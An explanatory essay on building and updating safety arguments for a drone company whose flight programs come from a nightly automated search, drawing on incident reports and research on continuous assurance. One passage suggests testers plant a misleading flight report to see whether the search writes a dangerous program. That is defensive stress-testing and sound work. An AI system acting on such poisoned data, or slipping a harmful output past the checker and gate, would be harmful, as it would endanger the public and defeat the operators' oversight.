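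The company can get stronger evidence about its brakes and sensors than about late deliveries, because the brakes and sensors stay the same when the program changes, while the record of late deliveries has to start again. By the rule of three, the company needs three million flights without a fault to support a fault rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per flight. At 5,000 flights a day, this takes 600 days, and the count is valid only if new programs don't wear out the brakes faster.

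Flight records are much weaker evidence for the checker's figure, because the search may eventually find a program that exploits a bug no earlier program triggered. All 5,000 of the next day's flights would then use that program. The company would have to base this figure on proofs, a second checker and attempts by testers to get a harmful program through, and it should treat 10⁻⁷ as a rough judgement.

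A low probability of failure doesn't remove the need for a backup. The US FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* tells airliner designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the result isn't catastrophic. It also says that calculated probabilities should complement engineering judgement, not replace it. By the same reasoning, the drone company should fit a parachute even if it believes the brakes fail only once in a million flights.

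### Two ways the assumptions have failed

In December 2024, two Amazon drones shut off their motors in light rain at a test range in Oregon, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* reports that faulty readings from a laser sensor made the software treat the drones as landed. According to US investigators, a software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain. An earlier model also had two switches that detected contact with the ground, and it required two of its three sensors to agree. Amazon calls the reporting misleading and disputes that the old switches would necessarily have prevented the crashes.

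The two faults were probably not independent, because both drones had the same software and met the same rain. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. The union bound doesn't need independence, but the company would still need a new figure for sensor faults after such an update.

The crashes also reveal a hazard missing from the company's table. A drone can keep enough distance to stop before every wall and still fall if its motors shut off in flight. The company could add a rule that the motors stop only when two different kinds of sensor detect the ground.

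On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona. According to the record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident investigations, ground crews had scanned the area at about 6:58 that morning and found nothing in the way. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. Nobody was hurt. The crews normally scanned only twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so by the first collision their evidence had been out of date for about two hours.

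Hodge and colleagues use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions that a system's safety argument covers, and warn that the argument's guarantees may not hold outside them. The crane had put the route outside this domain, though the drones had not changed. AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon found no fault with the drones or their technology and decided to change its procedures. This response is sensible, but it also shows that the procedures were part of the safety argument.

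The second drone hit the crane while its operator was still examining the damage from the first. A rule that grounds every drone on a route as soon as one stops reporting might have prevented the second collision, if the company could have applied it quickly enough.

### Keeping the argument up to date

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional safety cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. None of these assumptions holds for the drone company. Its program changes every evening, the simulator produces new evidence for each new program, and an automatic gate approves the change. The paper still considers safety cases among the most important tools for such systems, if developers can update them fast enough.

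Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for this in which the top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports the claim by showing that she changed the system through a controlled process and can undo the change. She also has to show that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one and that safety measurements stay within limits she set beforehand. The last part of the case is a record of who approved the update.

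A test that compares a new program with the old version may be too small to detect a slight decline. If each evening's program caused 1% more delays than the last and no test detected the increase, delays would be about 38 times as frequent after a year. The company should therefore also check each program's delays against a fixed limit, as it does for late deliveries.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe how software could keep track of which claims need new evidence:

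1. Engineers link each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that monitors can check during operation.
2. When a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software reopens the claim.
3. After a change, an impact analysis marks each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
4. Engineers decide which evidence to replace first, based on how critical the claim is and how much the new evidence would cost.
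5. They repeat the proof, simulation or review, and close the claim if the result supports it.

For the drone company, the third step might give these results:

| Change | Collision | Harmful code | Late delivery | Loss of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search produces a new program | Valid | Uncertain until the checker accepts it | Invalid until the program has flown 10,000 test flights | Valid |
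| The company fits new brakes | Invalid until engineers measure the braking | Valid | Uncertain | Valid |
| Someone finds a bug in the compiler | Uncertain if the filter uses the compiler | Invalid until engineers fix the bug and check the program again | Uncertain | Uncertain if the gate uses the compiler |
| A crane goes up beside a route | Uncertain until engineers show that the sensor can detect it | Valid | Uncertain | Valid |

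Two of the claims still hold when the program changes, because their evidence doesn't depend on it. Nightly updates are therefore practical if the company can run 10,000 simulated flights before morning.

So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only part of this scheme. Their example is an imaginary robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store, slows down when the radiation passes one threshold, and stops to await retrieval when it passes a higher one. Their software automatically rewrites the safety argument when the properties or results in a probability-checking tool change. Engineers still have to link results from another tool by hand, and monitoring during operation remains a proposal. An automatic update can reopen only claims that someone has written down, so it would not have added the missing hazard of motors that shut off in the air.

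### Restricting and testing the search

Sheth and colleagues suggest several remedies for open-ended systems, and three of them could fill gaps in the company's argument. *Constrained exploration* keeps the search close to behaviour already known to be safe. The company would have to measure closeness by how the drones fly, because two programs that differ by one character can send a drone in opposite directions. For example, it could reject any program that takes a drone more than 20 metres from routes an employee has reviewed. This would probably stop drones from flying past people's windows even if nobody had listed privacy as a hazard, but it would also stop the search from finding a much better route.

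A *complexity budget* limits how complicated an output may be or how much it may differ from the last one. If the company allowed only 20 changed lines per evening, an engineer could read every change. But the search could still replace all of a 200-line program in ten days, and one changed line can cause a crash. The budget therefore gives the company time to inspect programs but doesn't bound the harm they can do.

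*Continual evaluation* means testing the system throughout its life, with tests that change as the system does. Sheth and colleagues also want testers to attack the whole process, not only a finished product. For the drones, a tester might plant a misleading flight report in the archive to see whether the search responds by writing a dangerous program. This could reveal failures that tests of tonight's program would miss. But a test can give the company reason to withdraw a claim only after someone has thought to run it, so the company still needs the filter while it looks for new failures.

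### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety can't all be at their maximum in an open-ended system. They also make the stronger claim that "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". The drone company is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Suppose an engineer there used to read one program a day, rejected everything she couldn't understand and missed one dangerous program in 100. If the company replaces her with a checker that handles 100 programs a day, accepts strange programs that obey the language's rules and misses one dangerous program in a million, then speed, novelty and safety all improve.

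Once the company has no such improvements left, setting a stricter limit on late deliveries means testing fewer programs. Suppose its simulator can run a million flights a day. At 10,000 flights per program, the company can test 100 programs a day. A limit ten times as strict requires 100,000 flights per program, so the company can test only ten a day.

The restricted language also limits how novel the programs can be. If it gives them no access to a microphone, the search can't produce a drone that finds walls by echo. The company could add microphone access, but someone would first have to prove that the new language still preserves the property.

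The braking proof doesn't depend on the program, so more novelty doesn't weaken the collision claim, but it may create hazards that the claim doesn't cover.

Sheth and colleagues cite OpenClaw as evidence for their trade-off. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, and its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-ons, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that safety work can fall behind rapid growth, but not that it has to. Their advice that developers state openly how they balance the three goals is useful whether or not the trade-off can be avoided.

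### When the products are discoveries

The company needs a different safety argument if it sells the designs the search finds instead of flying them, because the harm then depends on who reads a design and what they build. For example, a rotor shape that makes drones almost silent would please the company's neighbours, but it could also help someone film through bedroom windows unnoticed.

| Part of the argument | What it still establishes | Why it no longer bounds the harm |
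|---|---|---|
| Filter | The company's own drones have room to stop | Other people can build drones without the filter |
| Restricted language and checker | The calculations behind the design are correct | A correct design is also more useful to a spy |
| Statistical forecast | How often past discoveries led to known misuse | Misuse may take years to appear, and the next discovery may be unlike the earlier ones |
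| Gate | The search can't publish a design without approval | Nobody has a reliable test for how people will use the design |

The company also loses its ability to withdraw a claim in time, because it can't make people forget a design they have read the way it can ground its drones within minutes. One discovery can cause harm many times over, because any number of people can copy it. Even if 10,000 past discoveries caused no harm and the next one were a random draw from the same source, the chance of it helping someone make a weapon could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is far too high.

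The union bound still holds, but it now requires a probability of misuse that the company can't justify. If the company left this term out, the total would look reassuringly small but wouldn't bound the risk.

Some limits still work for discoveries. If every output is a list of 50 measurements of a rotor blade, the search won't produce a recipe for a virus. The company can also restrict access so that only five named reviewers see a design before its release. This bounds who can misuse the design before then, but the rest of the argument depends on the reviewers' judgement.

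Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar choice with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, possibly including better methods of making biological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which would probably slow progress a great deal. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know how to design a system that gets most of the benefits with little of the risk.

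The trade-off Sheth and colleagues describe is much harder to avoid here than for the drones, because no filter can limit what people do with an idea. Review by five people takes time, and a search that can describe only rotor blades cannot find a better battery.
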